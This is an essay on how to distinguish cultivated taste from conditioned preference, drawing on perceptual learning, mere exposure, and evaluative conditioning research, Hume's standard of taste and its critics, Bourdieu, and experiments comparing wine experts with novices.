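# Telling cultivated taste from conditioned preference: discrimination, stability and agreement as evidence

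## How a taste is made: training, exposure and conditioning

Taste here means a person's disposition to judge some things better than others, such as one wine or recording over another. It changes over a lifetime, partly through three processes that psychologists have studied for decades. Practice can teach someone to notice more in a wine (perceptual learning), repeated encounters can make them like it because they have had it before (the mere exposure effect), and drinking it in good company can make them like it because the company was good (evaluative conditioning). It is seldom obvious from the preference alone which process led to it.

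Suppose Marta and Paul love the same red Burgundy. Marta spent six years tasting it alongside neighbouring wines, usually without seeing the labels, and arguing with other tasters about what was in the glass. Over the same six years, Paul saw its advertisements and drank it at dinners with people he admired, who complimented him on his choice. Both now give it 95 points out of 100, pay for it gladly, and would be offended by the suggestion that someone else had instilled the preference. Telling them apart would take something other than an interview, because Paul has had six years of dinners at which to pick up the vocabulary.

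Marta has a cultivated taste, meaning that her disposition to judge has changed because she now perceives or understands more of the object. Paul has a conditioned preference, meaning that repetition, reward, pairing or prestige has produced his liking without any gain in what he perceives. Neither definition implies that the wine is good or bad. Paul may enjoy it as much as Marta does, and Marta could learn to perceive a great deal in a wine and still judge it perversely.

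In many fields, the difference between cultivated taste and conditioned preference hardly matters because judgments can be checked independently. A radiologist who calls a shadow a tumour eventually learns from the pathologist whether it was one. Wine, piano performances and prose have no such check. The only measure of their quality is the approval of judges, meaning anyone whose evaluations serve to rate things, expert or not. A producer can therefore raise a wine's score by improving the wine or by influencing the judges, and the score doesn't show which happened. Prize juries and editors choosing among manuscripts have the same problem. So does a company that adjusts an AI system toward whatever its human raters approve, if those raters have acquired some of their standards from the system.

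### Perceptual learning

Goldstone's *Perceptual Learning* (1998) defines perceptual learning as a fairly lasting change in the perceptual system that comes from the environment and improves the organism's ability to respond to it. This definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call a change of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* gives the example of a contrarian who likes only what other people do not, and who stops liking his favourite microbrew when he finds out that everyone has come to like it. The beer may well taste exactly as it did, so he has learned nothing perceptually. Someone who finds out that a symphony movement is a scherzo, but hears it just as before, has not learned perceptually either, because only a belief has changed.

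Cultivated taste is slightly broader than this because it includes understanding as well as perception. If the listener now judges the movement as a scherzo and thinks less of it because it plods, her judgment, unlike the contrarian's, has changed because she understands the movement better.

Goldstone sorts perceptual learning into four mechanisms. One is differentiation, in which people learn to distinguish things that once seemed identical. William James gave the example of a drinker who learns to tell the upper half of a bottle of Madeira from the lower half by taste. Sometimes familiarity is enough. Rats that could see cut-out shapes from their cages later learned to tell those shapes apart more easily than rats that had lived with other shapes, and people who practised identifying scribbles improved without feedback. Attaching a different label or response to each item usually speeds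 up the learning.

Unitization does the opposite, fusing several features into one. A reader of English takes in a familiar written word as a single unit, but sees a nonsense string as separate letters. Something similar has presumably happened when a wine taster recognises at a sniff a grape variety she once had to identify from its separate smells.

In attentional weighting, experience shifts attention toward the features that matter and away from the rest. Expert fencers, for example, watch an opponent's upper trunk, while novices look more at the upper legs. People can't simply undo this shift at will. In one experiment that Goldstone describes, people practised searching for certain letters, and those letters kept catching their attention after the task changed, even though ignoring them would have worked better. Experience can also shift attention to the wrong features. In an example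 from the Stanford entry, a badly coached golfer learns to watch the putter when he should be watching the ball. A wine course could likewise teach students to attend to something that has little to do with how good the wine is.

Stimulus imprinting is the development of a specialised detector for a thing, or part of a thing, that a person keeps meeting. The person comes to process it faster, more accurately and more fluently. A single earlier encounter can help someone identify an unclear or briefly flashed item, and the advantage lasts at least three weeks. This learning is tied to the particular cases a person has seen. For example, doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they met before, even if the shared features are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Of the four mechanisms, imprinting is the closest to Paul's situation, because fluency is also a leading explanation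 of why people like what they have met often.

Training may change perception itself or only improve the guesses people make from what they perceive. Some of its effects happen very early. Goldstone reports that practice at telling small movements apart changes the brain's electrical response within a tenth of a second of the stimulus appearing. The case of poultry sorters, who learn to tell male from female day-old chicks, is less clear, because college students who had read one short page of instructions about shape sorted photographs of chicks nearly as well as the experts did. Goldstone leaves open whether a page of text can change what a person sees. The answer matters less for taste, since the students plainly understood more about chicks than before they read the page.

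### Mere exposure

In the mere exposure effect, people like something more because they have encountered it repeatedly. Robert Zajonc made the effect famous in 1968, and Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, count more than a hundred experiments that have found it since. Usually, people watch a slideshow in which some images appear nine times, some three times, some once and some not at all, and then say how much they like each one. Nobody praises the images or pairs them with anything pleasant.

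Repeated exposure can have a small effect on liking, and a much larger one on recognition. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) showed students meaningless contours 0, 1, 10 or 20 times, for one second each, and then asked how pleasant each contour was and whether they had seen it before. Among the 842 students with usable ratings of the visible contours, pleasantness rose slightly with repetition (a standardised effect of 0.17) and recognition rose far more (0.82). When the experimenters hid contours from awareness by flashing bright patterns to the other eye, repetition increased neither pleasantness nor recognition. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on another team that looked for the effect on liking with faces and found none.

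Repetition may increase liking for at least three reasons. One is that familiar things are easier to process, and people enjoy the ease. Zajonc's explanation was that animals are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. Mrkva and Van Boven argue instead for salience, because an image that appears more often than its neighbours stands out from them. They cite earlier experiments in which people rated Chinese characters on a scale from −3 to +3. Characters that appeared nine times averaged 0.77 when the others in the slideshow appeared three times, and 0.20 when the others appeared 81 times. This comparison is only suggestive, since it runs across separate experiments. But when Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute exposure independently, relative exposure raised liking and absolute exposure had no significant effect. On this view, Paul's Burgundy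 benefited from being more visible than its rivals. Exposure also made people's evaluations more extreme and more emotional, so warm feelings about something are poor evidence that a person has looked at it closely.

Repeated exposure can stop increasing liking and begin to reduce it. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall, in an inverted U, for visual material but not for sounds. *Optimising Repeated Exposure* found a similar pattern in a trial that gave kindergarten children daikon, an unfamiliar vegetable. The children who tasted it most often improved fastest, then levelled off and dropped back by the seventh tasting. When people give their ratings may also matter. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized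 Photographic Images*, experiments that find rising liking usually have people look first and rate later, while those that collect a rating at every viewing tend to find falling ratings. A professional judge, who rates all day, is closer to the second case.

Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, distinguishes a preference for an item someone has already encountered from a preference for new items of the same kind. He argues that the exposure experiments with paintings concern only the first kind of preference. Seeing a particular Sisley often may raise a viewer's opinion of that Sisley without changing their opinion of the next one. Yet the liking does sometimes spread to new items. People who have seen several faces, for example, come to prefer a composite of them that they have never seen. Paul might therefore come to like other Burgundies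 from the same village without having learned anything about them, so a preference that extends to new cases does not prove cultivation.

### Evaluative conditioning

Evaluative conditioning is a change in liking for one thing because it was paired with another that the person already liked or disliked. Unlike mere exposure, it requires this pairing. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal influence on preferences*. They chose eight neutral grey drawings of cars and, for each participant, randomly assigned each car to pleasant or unpleasant sounds. Each car appeared ten times with a sound of its assigned kind. Participants then rated the cars and, from pairs of cars, picked the one they would want to buy. When the cars had been shown for a full second, participants preferred those paired with pleasant sounds. Because the assignment was random, the cars themselves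 could not explain the difference.

Heycke and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this works when people hardly see the car. Very brief presentations had no effect in two experiments, but a third found some indication of an effect at 20 milliseconds. Theorists still disagree about whether conditioning needs awareness of the pairing. Awareness clearly does not prevent it, since the robust effect came from cars in plain view. Paul may remember every one of those dinners, but knowing where a preference came from does not make it cultivated.

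With food and drink, a flavour is often paired with something else in the food or drink itself, or with its effect on the body. Hong (2025), in *How we learn to like*, reviews three forms of this learning. In flavour-flavour learning, people come to like a new flavour because it arrives with one they already like, such as the sugar in their first coffees. In flavour-consequence learning, the liking comes from what happens after swallowing, such as the alertness that follows caffeine. In flavour-nutrient learning, the reward is calories. Wine supplies both calories and a pleasant consequence to Paul, and also to Marta if she swallows it.

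Outside the laboratory, exposure to art usually comes with cues about its quality. Nanay observes that a painting's presence in a museum or an art book implies that it is good. Parents may also tell their children outright how beautiful it is. Years of museum visits therefore combine repetition with prestige, and an observer who attributes the resulting preference to familiarity alone is probably missing much of the cause.

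### Where the processes mix

Marta and Paul have so far stood for separate processes, but in real drinkers the two can overlap, because the same repeated encounters can both raise liking and sharpen perception. Hong describes an experiment in which Indonesian consumers tasted stir-fried spinach seasoned with different versions of doenjang, a Korean soybean paste unfamiliar to them. At first they liked the samples about equally. After four exposures they could say which doenjang suited the dish best. They apparently needed no teaching; repetition gave them a frame of reference, which helped them form a more detailed preference.

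Heavy drinkers of coffee and chrysanthemum tea used more descriptive terms that distinguished the samples, including difficult ones such as "full-bodied". But frequent coffee drinkers were also less sensitive than occasional ones to astringency and earthy flavours. These comparisons are between people who already drink a lot and people who do not, so some of the differences may have been there from the start. A person who notices more in coffee has more reason to drink it.

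The evidence on cheese is harder to interpret. Korean consumers who were new to Gorgonzola, Emmental and Parmigiano Reggiano ticked words such as "bitter" and "off-flavour" on a checklist less often after repeated tasting. They may have stopped perceiving the bitterness, or still perceived it but no longer minded it. They may also have begun to notice other flavours as the bitterness became less prominent. Hong offers a similar explanation for American kimchi eaters who come to prefer it spicier and more fermented, suggesting that they notice other flavours once the burn is less prominent. Only this last explanation is a clear case of cultivation, and a count of negative words cannot distinguish it from the other two.

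Perceptual learning also affects how far conditioning generalises. A rat that gets ill after one flavour will normally avoid similar flavours as well. If it has already tasted two similar flavours in alternation, it tells them apart better, and an aversion to one spreads less to the other. Experiments have found that alternating exposure improves discrimination in humans too. A well-trained palate may therefore still acquire conditioned likings, but they will be more specific to particular flavours.

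Music allows better-controlled study of the mixture. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* (Kathios, Sachs and colleagues, 2024) reports nine studies with 1,185 adults, using melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale. Most musical systems are built on the octave, a doubling of frequency, but this scale divides a tripling into 13 steps, so listeners bring almost no habits to it. In the first study, people heard melodies 2, 4, 8 or 16 times while listening for a wobbling note, a task meant to keep them attentive. They then rated those melodies and two new ones, each in its original form and in a version whose ending broke the scale's rules of harmony.

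Liking rose with repetition, and people also preferred the endings that followed the rules, but both effects were small. Across the first four studies, with 667 listeners, the standardised coefficients on liking were 0.04 for repetition and 0.10 for rule-following endings. Repetition had a coefficient of 0.33 on familiarity. Liking seems to have depended more on the particular tunes people had heard than on the system behind them. In a later study, Kathios and colleagues swapped the two sets, and listeners who heard the rule-breaking endings during the exposure phase then preferred those endings. This makes it doubtful that the earlier preference for rule-following endings was a cultivated taste that depended on grasping how the music works.

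The same experiments show that people can learn melodies without enjoying them much. Listeners in the lowest third on a questionnaire about musical enjoyment became just as familiar with the melodies as everyone else, but liked them less than the middle third did. Two people with musical anhedonia, who take no pleasure in music, also had less trouble learning the melodies than enjoying them. Since the contour experiments show that liking can also grow from very little knowledge, finding knowledge and liking in the same person does not establish that either produced the other.

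Even formal teaching, which should be the clearest case of cultivation, can be hard to tell from conditioning. Hong cites a study in which people who took lessons about black tea along with their tastings became better at picking out high-quality tea than people who had only drunk it for the same period. The lessons covered what each type of tea was like, and the students came to base their ideal on floral and fruity notes, the recognised signs of a good black tea. They may have learned to perceive those notes, or learned that approving of them was correct, or both. Hong concludes that the perceptual and cognitive contributions remain hard to separate in studies of this sort.

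Cultivated taste and conditioned preference therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the judgment is caused by what the drinker has learned to perceive. After six years of drinking Burgundy, Paul must perceive more in it than he did at the start. Marta must have some fond memories of her tasting group, and a teacher whose approval she wanted. But her 95 points should fall a long way without what she has learned to notice, and only a point or two without the fond memories. The reverse should be true for Paul. Nobody can remove either influence from a living drinker to test this, so the evidence has to come from features of the judgments themselves.

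### Four markers and a rule for weighing them

A marker is a measurable feature of someone's judgments that one might offer as evidence of a cultivated taste. Four are in common use. Discrimination is the ability to respond differently to things that differ. Stability is how closely judges repeat their own judgments when they assess the same thing again. Agreement is how closely different judges' ratings of the same things match. Resistance to irrelevant cues is how little a judgment changes when someone alters the price, the sponsor's logo or anything else that should not affect it.

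Conditioning can also produce some of these four qualities. A strong enough advertising campaign would give Paul a very stable opinion, and give it to his friends too. In *BRAND*, a database of ratings of brands and logos, the liking scores that two independent groups gave to the same brands correlated at 0.79, which is close agreement by most standards. People also tended to like the brands they knew better, with a correlation of 0.73, though part of that may reflect people buying, and so getting to know, what they already like. The agreement between the groups doesn't show that either had a cultivated taste in logos.

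So the bare presence of a marker decides nothing. It is evidence of cultivation only so far as it is likelier under cultivation than under conditioning. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the marker if the taste is cultivated, divided by the probability of seeing it if the preference is conditioned. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

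odds after = odds before × P(marker | cultivated) / P(marker | conditioned)

Heycke and colleagues compare their own hypotheses using the Bayes factor, a related quantity that also measures how far a result should shift the odds between two explanations.

Suppose drinkers have to pick out their favourite Burgundy, blind, from among three similar wines, and that 80 in 100 drinkers like Marta pass, compared with 40 in 100 like Paul. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 80/40, or 2. Someone who began with even odds that a stranger's taste is cultivated should move to two to one after a pass, a probability of about 67 per cent. The ratio for a failure is 20/60, which takes the odds to one to three, or 25 per cent. Now suppose that 75 in 100 drinkers like Paul pass, because six years of drinking one wine have made it easy to recognise. The ratio for a pass drops to about 1.07, and a pass moves the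 probability from 50 per cent to only 52. The test is now nearly useless, even though drinkers like Marta do as well as before, because drinkers like Paul do almost as well.

The starting odds also matter. If only one drinker in ten is like Marta, a drinker who passes the better version of the test still has only about an 18 per cent chance of being like her. A second marker helps only to the extent that it adds new information. The two likelihood ratios can be multiplied if passing one test makes passing the other no more likely, both among cultivated drinkers and among conditioned ones. Stability and agreement may well fail that condition in Paul's circle, where one advertising campaign could have produced both.

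## Hume's true judges and the charge of circularity

Philosophers were arguing about how to recognise a good judge of art long before psychologists measured any of these markers. The most influential attempt is David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which tries to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty is only a feeling. Hume wrote it in some haste to fill out a book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him the rest was too slim to print and sell. The replacement essay lists five qualities that distinguish a true judge from a pretender, and several closely resemble the markers of cultivated taste.

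### From feeling to a standard

Hume starts from a difference between opinions and feelings. Of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact, only one can be true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object include no false ones, because a feeling does not represent anything in the object. Hume accepts that beauty belongs to the feeling and not to the object, which seems to imply that people should be content with their own taste and leave everyone else's alone.

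Hardly anyone accepts that all tastes are equal when two works are far apart in merit. Hume thinks ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would be as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. The idea seems plausible only when the works are nearly equal.

Hume explains the absurdity by claiming that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities in objects to tend to please people and others to displease them. His evidence is that Homer, who pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite all the changes in religion, government and language. Critics can work out rules of art by observing what has pleased so widely, but these rules are generalisations from experience and so may need correcting.

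A quality that pleases most people may not please a particular person if something interferes with their judgment. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and envy, distraction or inexperience can spoil a judgment in the same way. Hume compares beauty with colour. People call the colour an object shows in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if they believe that colour exists only in the mind. Beauty can likewise have a standard without being in the object, provided that some people are in the right condition to feel it. Few people are, and Hume concludes that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

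Hume does not expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume regards such differences as blameless. Some scholars take the true judges to be ideal figures who would never differ, while others take them to be real people with unavoidable leanings. Only real people can give actual verdicts, and when they differ it is hard to tell a blameless difference from a defect. Aesthetics Today (2016), a philosophy blog, gives the example of an extremely good film critic who thinks *Citizen Kane* is overblown kitsch. She has presumably seen it several times, so a single bad viewing would not explain her verdict.

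### The five qualities

Delicacy is the ability to perceive every ingredient in a mixture, however small. Strong flavours do not test a palate, in Hume's view, because anyone can taste them.

Practice improves delicacy. People new to a kind of art have only a confused feeling about it and can say at most that the whole is beautiful or ugly. With experience they begin to notice the merits and faults of each part. Hume also wants critics to go over the same work more than once, because the first reading is hurried and because some showy beauties please at first but soon lose their appeal.

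A critic learns how good a work is by comparing it with others. Even the crudest painting has some lustre and some likeness to its subject, and a person who has seen nothing better may admire it greatly.

Freedom from prejudice means attending to nothing but the work, which requires more than ignoring the label. Critics must forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and also take the position of the audience the author had in mind. To judge an ancient speech fairly, a reader has to know whom the orator was addressing and what those people believed. The price of a wine can be hidden because it should not affect the judgment, but a reader needs to know the date and occasion of the speech.

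Strong sense is the ability to reason about a work, which means holding its parts in mind together, seeing how they fit, and judging whether they serve its purpose. It also keeps prejudice in check.

Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that these five differ in kind. Only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving it, and the other two are general virtues of the mind that taste often needs.

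Delicacy is roughly what psychologists now call discrimination, freedom from prejudice includes resistance to irrelevant cues, and a joint verdict requires agreement. Hume's list omits stability, although he says that an unpractised critic judges with confusion and hesitation. Practice is the weakest of the five as evidence of cultivation, because Paul has had six years of it too. Comparison distinguishes him from Marta better, since only she tasted the Burgundy against its neighbours.

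### The key and the thong

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen give their opinion of a large cask of supposedly excellent old wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also thinks it good, but notices a taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them, but when the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

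The key is strong evidence that the kinsmen had perceived something real. If they had been inventing faults to sound impressive, they could have named many others, so two correct guesses would be very unlikely. The evidence also doesn't depend on anyone's taste, since even a person who hates wine can see the key.

The key does not show that the kinsmen were right to call the wine good, or that a trace of iron makes a wine worse, or by how much. Some wine writers now use "leather" as praise for a mature red, so two equally delicate tasters might detect the same trace of leather, and one might rate the wine higher for it and the other lower. Windsor also points out that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather and iron with a judgment of the wine's quality. There is also some doubt about the kinsmen's delicacy. Hume requires that nothing escape a delicate palate, but one man missed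 the iron and the other missed the leather, or at least neither mentioned what the other had tasted.

Hume changed the story to suit his purpose. MacLachlan notes in *Hume and the Standard of Taste* that in the original, one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Hume made the tasting more ordinary and added the mockery, which turned a tall tale into a dispute that evidence could settle.

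For literature and painting, Hume proposes that the rules of art can serve the same purpose as the key. Suppose a critic fails to notice a fault in a poem. His opponent states a rule, illustrates it with examples in which the critic himself feels the fault, and shows that the poem has the same fault. The critic must then conclude that he lacks delicacy. Windsor gives an example from Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which a disciple's receding hand is too large. A visitor who missed this, but who accepts that bad proportion spoils a realistic painting, has some reason to defer to a companion who noticed it. Windsor adds that such rules have exceptions, because the same hand would not be a flaw in a cubist picture.

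MacLachlan objects that producing a rule is not much like finding a key, since somebody first has to accept the rule. He also observes that Sancho's kinsmen were a minority whom the key proved right against the crowd, whereas the bad critic is judged wrong because he disagrees with the general judgment.

Part of Hume's procedure survives this objection because it needs no general judgment. He says that if a strong dose of some quality pleases or displeases a person with delicate taste, a weak dose mixed with other things should also affect them. An experimenter could test Paul by giving him wine with enough iron in it to put him off, then giving him his Burgundy with a trace of iron and seeing whether his score falls. The test relies on Paul's own dislike, so nobody has to decide whether iron is bad. A fall would show that he detects the trace and also, unlike a test of detection alone, that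 his liking depends on what he detects. It would not show where his dislike of iron came from.

### Breaking the circle

Critics of the essay have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Peter Kivy took up the charge in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967), an article that Babich (2019), in *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*, reprints. He states the circle in three steps:

1. Good works of art are those that good critics approve.
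2. Good critics are those who have the five qualities.
3. Critics who have the five qualities are those who approve good works of art.

If the third step is the only way to find out who has the qualities, the definition is useless, because a panel could certify itself by admiring the works it had already declared good.

Kivy tries to break the circle by finding signs of a true judge's qualities outside art. People show good sense in all sorts of reasoning and fairness in moral disputes. For delicacy, he turns to an earlier essay in which Hume links delicate taste to delicate passion, a strong emotional sensitivity to the events of life. A critic's friends could therefore form an opinion of all three qualities without knowing her views on art. Kivy concedes that practice and comparison remain circular. Hume describes them as the study of kinds of beauty and degrees of excellence, and an observer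 would already have to recognise beauty to know whether a critic had been studying it.

Windsor disagrees with Kivy about delicacy, practice and comparison. He thinks practice and comparison don't make Hume's account circular, because a critic needs to have met many varied works, bad as well as good, and anyone can check that without knowing which are which. Delicacy is harder to clear of the charge. Windsor points out that Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for the sorrows of delicate passion, which would be odd advice if the two usually came together. He also distinguishes being easily moved from noticing small things. Someone who weeps at a wedding, for example, may not notice that the organist is playing wrong notes. Windsor seems right on both points.

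Windsor's own answer to the charge of circularity is the test of time. Works such as Homer's have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, and this fact about the general public doesn't depend on who the true judges are. Critics can therefore draw the rules of art from those works without circularity, then use the rules to identify delicate judges, who can go on to assess new works.

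But it may not start from a reliable place. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, largely, on the usual account, because of one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it does not matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts. But some of Hume's own verdicts have not lasted. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has more readers today than anything Addison wrote.

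A more serious difficulty is that conditioning can also last for centuries. Hume expects a false reputation to fade once a work reaches foreigners and later generations, whom the author's friends and enemies cannot influence. But schools can still influence them. Greek children learned to read from Homer, and educated Europeans of Hume's day studied him in school, where they were taught that he was great. Zahrádka (2014), in *Does "Great" Art Exist?*, describes how some theorists infer from the existence of a canon that certain features of artworks are naturally connected with a favourable response. This inference is weak if teaching and repetition could have preserved the same canon anyway. Long survival is probably still some evidence, since many works taught in schools have been forgotten, but it cannot show by itself that the judges are true judges.

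Kivy thinks that Hume escapes the circle but faces a regress. Suppose Smith defends a poem by citing a critic, and Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. To say that a critic has good sense is partly to describe him and partly to praise him, so a disagreement about a poem's value has become one about a person's value. Hume had insisted that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact, open to argument and evidence. Windsor defends him by separating two questions, whether a critic has a quality and whether the quality is a good one for a critic to have. Facts can settle the first. For the second, Hume relies on everyone agreeing that the qualities are valuable, and Windsor doubts that everyone does. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for refusing to study a painting before judging it.

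### Why want a true judge's preferences?

Even if everyone could identify the true judges, it is not obvious why other people should care what those judges like. Jerrold Levinson, an American philosopher of art, called this the "real problem" in 2002. Someone who enjoys a Burgundy, for example, may reasonably ask why it should matter to him that a true judge prefers another wine.

Levinson answers that the judge's preference is a sign of what Paul is missing. As Riggle (2015) summarises the view in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, which are works that have stood the test of time. Because these critics have shown that they can get the most from works of proven power, they are good guides to the power of other works. Their preferences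 give Paul a reason to think that he too would find more in the other wine if he learned how to taste it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* builds on this idea and treats the standard as a predictive tool that people want because it helps them find the works that will please them most.

Riggle doubts that everyone should want to become such a critic. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers him access to all aesthetic value, but the training might loosen his attachment to the things he already loves, a loss Riggle compares to drifting away from close friends. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that someone like Oliver is unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of himself would respond, because training changes a person's character as well as their perception, and people's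 responses to art depend on their own history.

Levinson's argument also fails to separate cultivation from conditioning. Paul might enjoy the other wine more after a year of lessons, but a year of drinking it with people he admired might increase his enjoyment just as much. Either way, the prediction that he would come to prefer it would be correct, and he would sincerely report that he had been missing something. The extra pleasure would support Levinson only if it came from something Paul had learned to perceive.

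### Bourdieu's rival account

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a much less flattering explanation of the true judge. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of more than a thousand people in France in the 1960s to argue that taste follows social class. People with more education and parents of higher social standing were more likely to choose Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* from a list of musical works, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. Educated people were also more likely to say that a cabbage or tree bark could make a beautiful photograph.

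Bourdieu attributed these patterns to habitus, his term for the lasting dispositions that people absorb from their upbringing. A child who grows up with paintings on the walls learns to talk about them without noticing. As an adult she is at ease in a gallery, and both she and other people mistake that ease for a natural gift. Her taste then sets her apart from those who lack it. On this account, Hume's true judge is a gentleman with the leisure to practise and the money to compare works, who mistakes the preferences of his class for human nature. Hume encourages this suspicion when he says that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

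But a taste can come from a privileged upbringing and still be cultivated. If medical students come mostly from wealthy families, the ability to read an X-ray will also correlate with class, yet radiologists will still see tumours that other people miss. Bourdieu himself held that understanding a work of art requires a code, which schools and families pass on unequally, so someone who has the code does understand more. His surveys show who has which preferences, but cannot separate how much of each preference depends on that understanding from how much depends on the wish to belong.

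Researchers can measure some of the qualities Hume requires of a true judge without first deciding which works are good. Delicacy is the most promising of these. An experimenter who mixes a drink knows its ingredients and can check whether a taster detects them, regardless of where the taster trained. The method is harder to apply to prose. An editor can plant a contradiction in a novel and see which readers notice it, but has no comparable way to check whether they can detect good rhythm in a sentence. Researchers can partly measure strong sense by asking questions that have correct answers, such as where a theme returns in a sonata. They can also easily record how much experience a critic has and how varied it is, but not what the critic gained from it.

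Someone must decide which information is irrelevant before experimenters can test for prejudice with a false label or price, and with art that decision can be contentious. The test also detects only prejudices that depend on the label. A listener brought up to look down on waltzes will do so just as firmly when nobody tells her the composer's name.

The judges' joint verdict is the weakest evidence against Bourdieu. Researchers can measure how closely critics agree, but both Hume and Bourdieu would predict agreement among people who had attended the same schools and studied the same masterpieces.

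## Finer discrimination in smell and taste

Finding the key and thong in the cask settled a single dispute. To learn whether someone can taste a difference, psychologists test them many times without revealing which sample is which, then compare the answers with what guessing would produce. They have tested wine experts since the 1950s. The experts usually remember wines better than novices do, but on most tests their sense of smell is no more sensitive.

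### Measuring discrimination

The classic method is the triangle test. A taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will still be right one time in three. Over eight rounds, a guesser gets six or more right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of six is hard to attribute to luck.

A low score is harder to interpret. Suppose a taster notices the difference in half the rounds and guesses in the rest. On average she will be right two times in three, but she will get at least six out of eight right slightly less than half the time. Short tests therefore fail many people who can taste the difference, and much of the evidence about wine experts comes from short tests on small groups. One of the first experiments, by Walk in 1966, compared four experts with four novices over eight trials. *Wine expertise* (Spence and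 Wang, 2019) reports that only the experts did significantly better than chance.

In a same-different test, the taster gets two samples and says whether they are the same. The score depends partly on how readily the taster says "different", which psychologists call the response criterion. A taster who always says "different" will catch every real difference without tasting anything. The same problem arises when an experimenter asks whether a single glass has a fault.

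Signal detection theory separates the criterion from sensitivity, meaning how well the person can tell. The experimenter records two proportions. The hit rate is the share of faulty glasses that the taster calls faulty, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound glasses that the taster calls faulty. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

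Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 31 per cent becomes about −0.5. A person who cannot tell the glasses apart has a d′ of 0.

Suppose Paul takes a course on wine faults. Beforehand, over several evenings, he tries 100 glasses with a trace of cork taint and 100 without. He calls 69 of the tainted glasses tainted, and 31 of the clean ones. His d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. After the course he calls 84 of the tainted glasses tainted, but also 50 of the clean ones, so his d′ is 1 − 0, still 1. Paul has learned to suspect cork taint more often without getting any better at tasting it, although his hits alone would suggest that the course had worked. His total of correct answers has fallen from 138 to 134.

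The triangle test largely avoids this problem. The taster has to choose one of the three glasses, so being quick to suspect a difference doesn't help.

### Wine experts and novices

Wine experts are mostly no better than other people at detecting faint smells. A common test measures the detection threshold, which is the weakest solution of butanol, a chemical-smelling alcohol, that a person can tell from a blank. Hong lists three such comparisons. Bende and Nordin tested 16 experts and 16 novices, and Parr's team tested groups of 11 and later groups of 14. None found a significant difference. Poupon, Fernandez and Frasnelli (2019), in *Sommelier Students Display Superior Abilities to Identify but Not to Detect*, also found no significant difference between 25 sommelier students and 29 untrained people when they used another odorant, phenylethyl alcohol.

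Butanol is uncommon in wine, so it may be the wrong thing to test. Tempere's team measured thresholds for ten compounds that matter in wine, using between 100 and 150 experts. Expertise was associated with a lower threshold for only two of them. One was diacetyl, which smells of butter and which wine courses teach students to look for. The other was a mixture of ethylphenols, which a spoilage yeast produces. Experts had no advantage with cork taint, and Spence and Wang suggest that sensitivity to it may depend more on genes than on training. Reviewers disagree about the result of an experiment on another fault, which compared 9 winemakers with 14 other people. Hong reports no difference, while Spence and Wang report lower thresholds among the winemakers.

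Wine experts do better than novices at remembering smells. Parr, White and Heatherbell (2004), in *Exploring the Nature of Wine Expertise*, asked 14 experts and 14 novices whether they had smelled each of a set of wine-related odours earlier in the session. The experts were better at this, but people who recognised odours well were not especially good at naming them. Parr and her colleagues concluded that the advantage came from perceptual skill rather than vocabulary. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016), which tested 24 experts and 24 novices, also found that naming ability did not predict memory. In that study, the experts remembered whole wines better than the novices did, but had no advantage with separate wine-related odours, which Parr's experts had recognised better.

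Experts are often better at naming smells too. Poupon and colleagues found that sommelier students more often picked the right name for an odour from four options. *Comparison of the ability of wine experts and novices* (Tempere, Hamtat and colleagues, 2016) found the same advantage when comparing 39 experts with 41 novices, though the experts took longer to answer. In Bende and Nordin's study, experts did better than novices on only a few of 16 household smells, including lemon and cinnamon. Better naming is weak evidence of finer perception, because experts may smell what everyone else smells and simply know what to call it.

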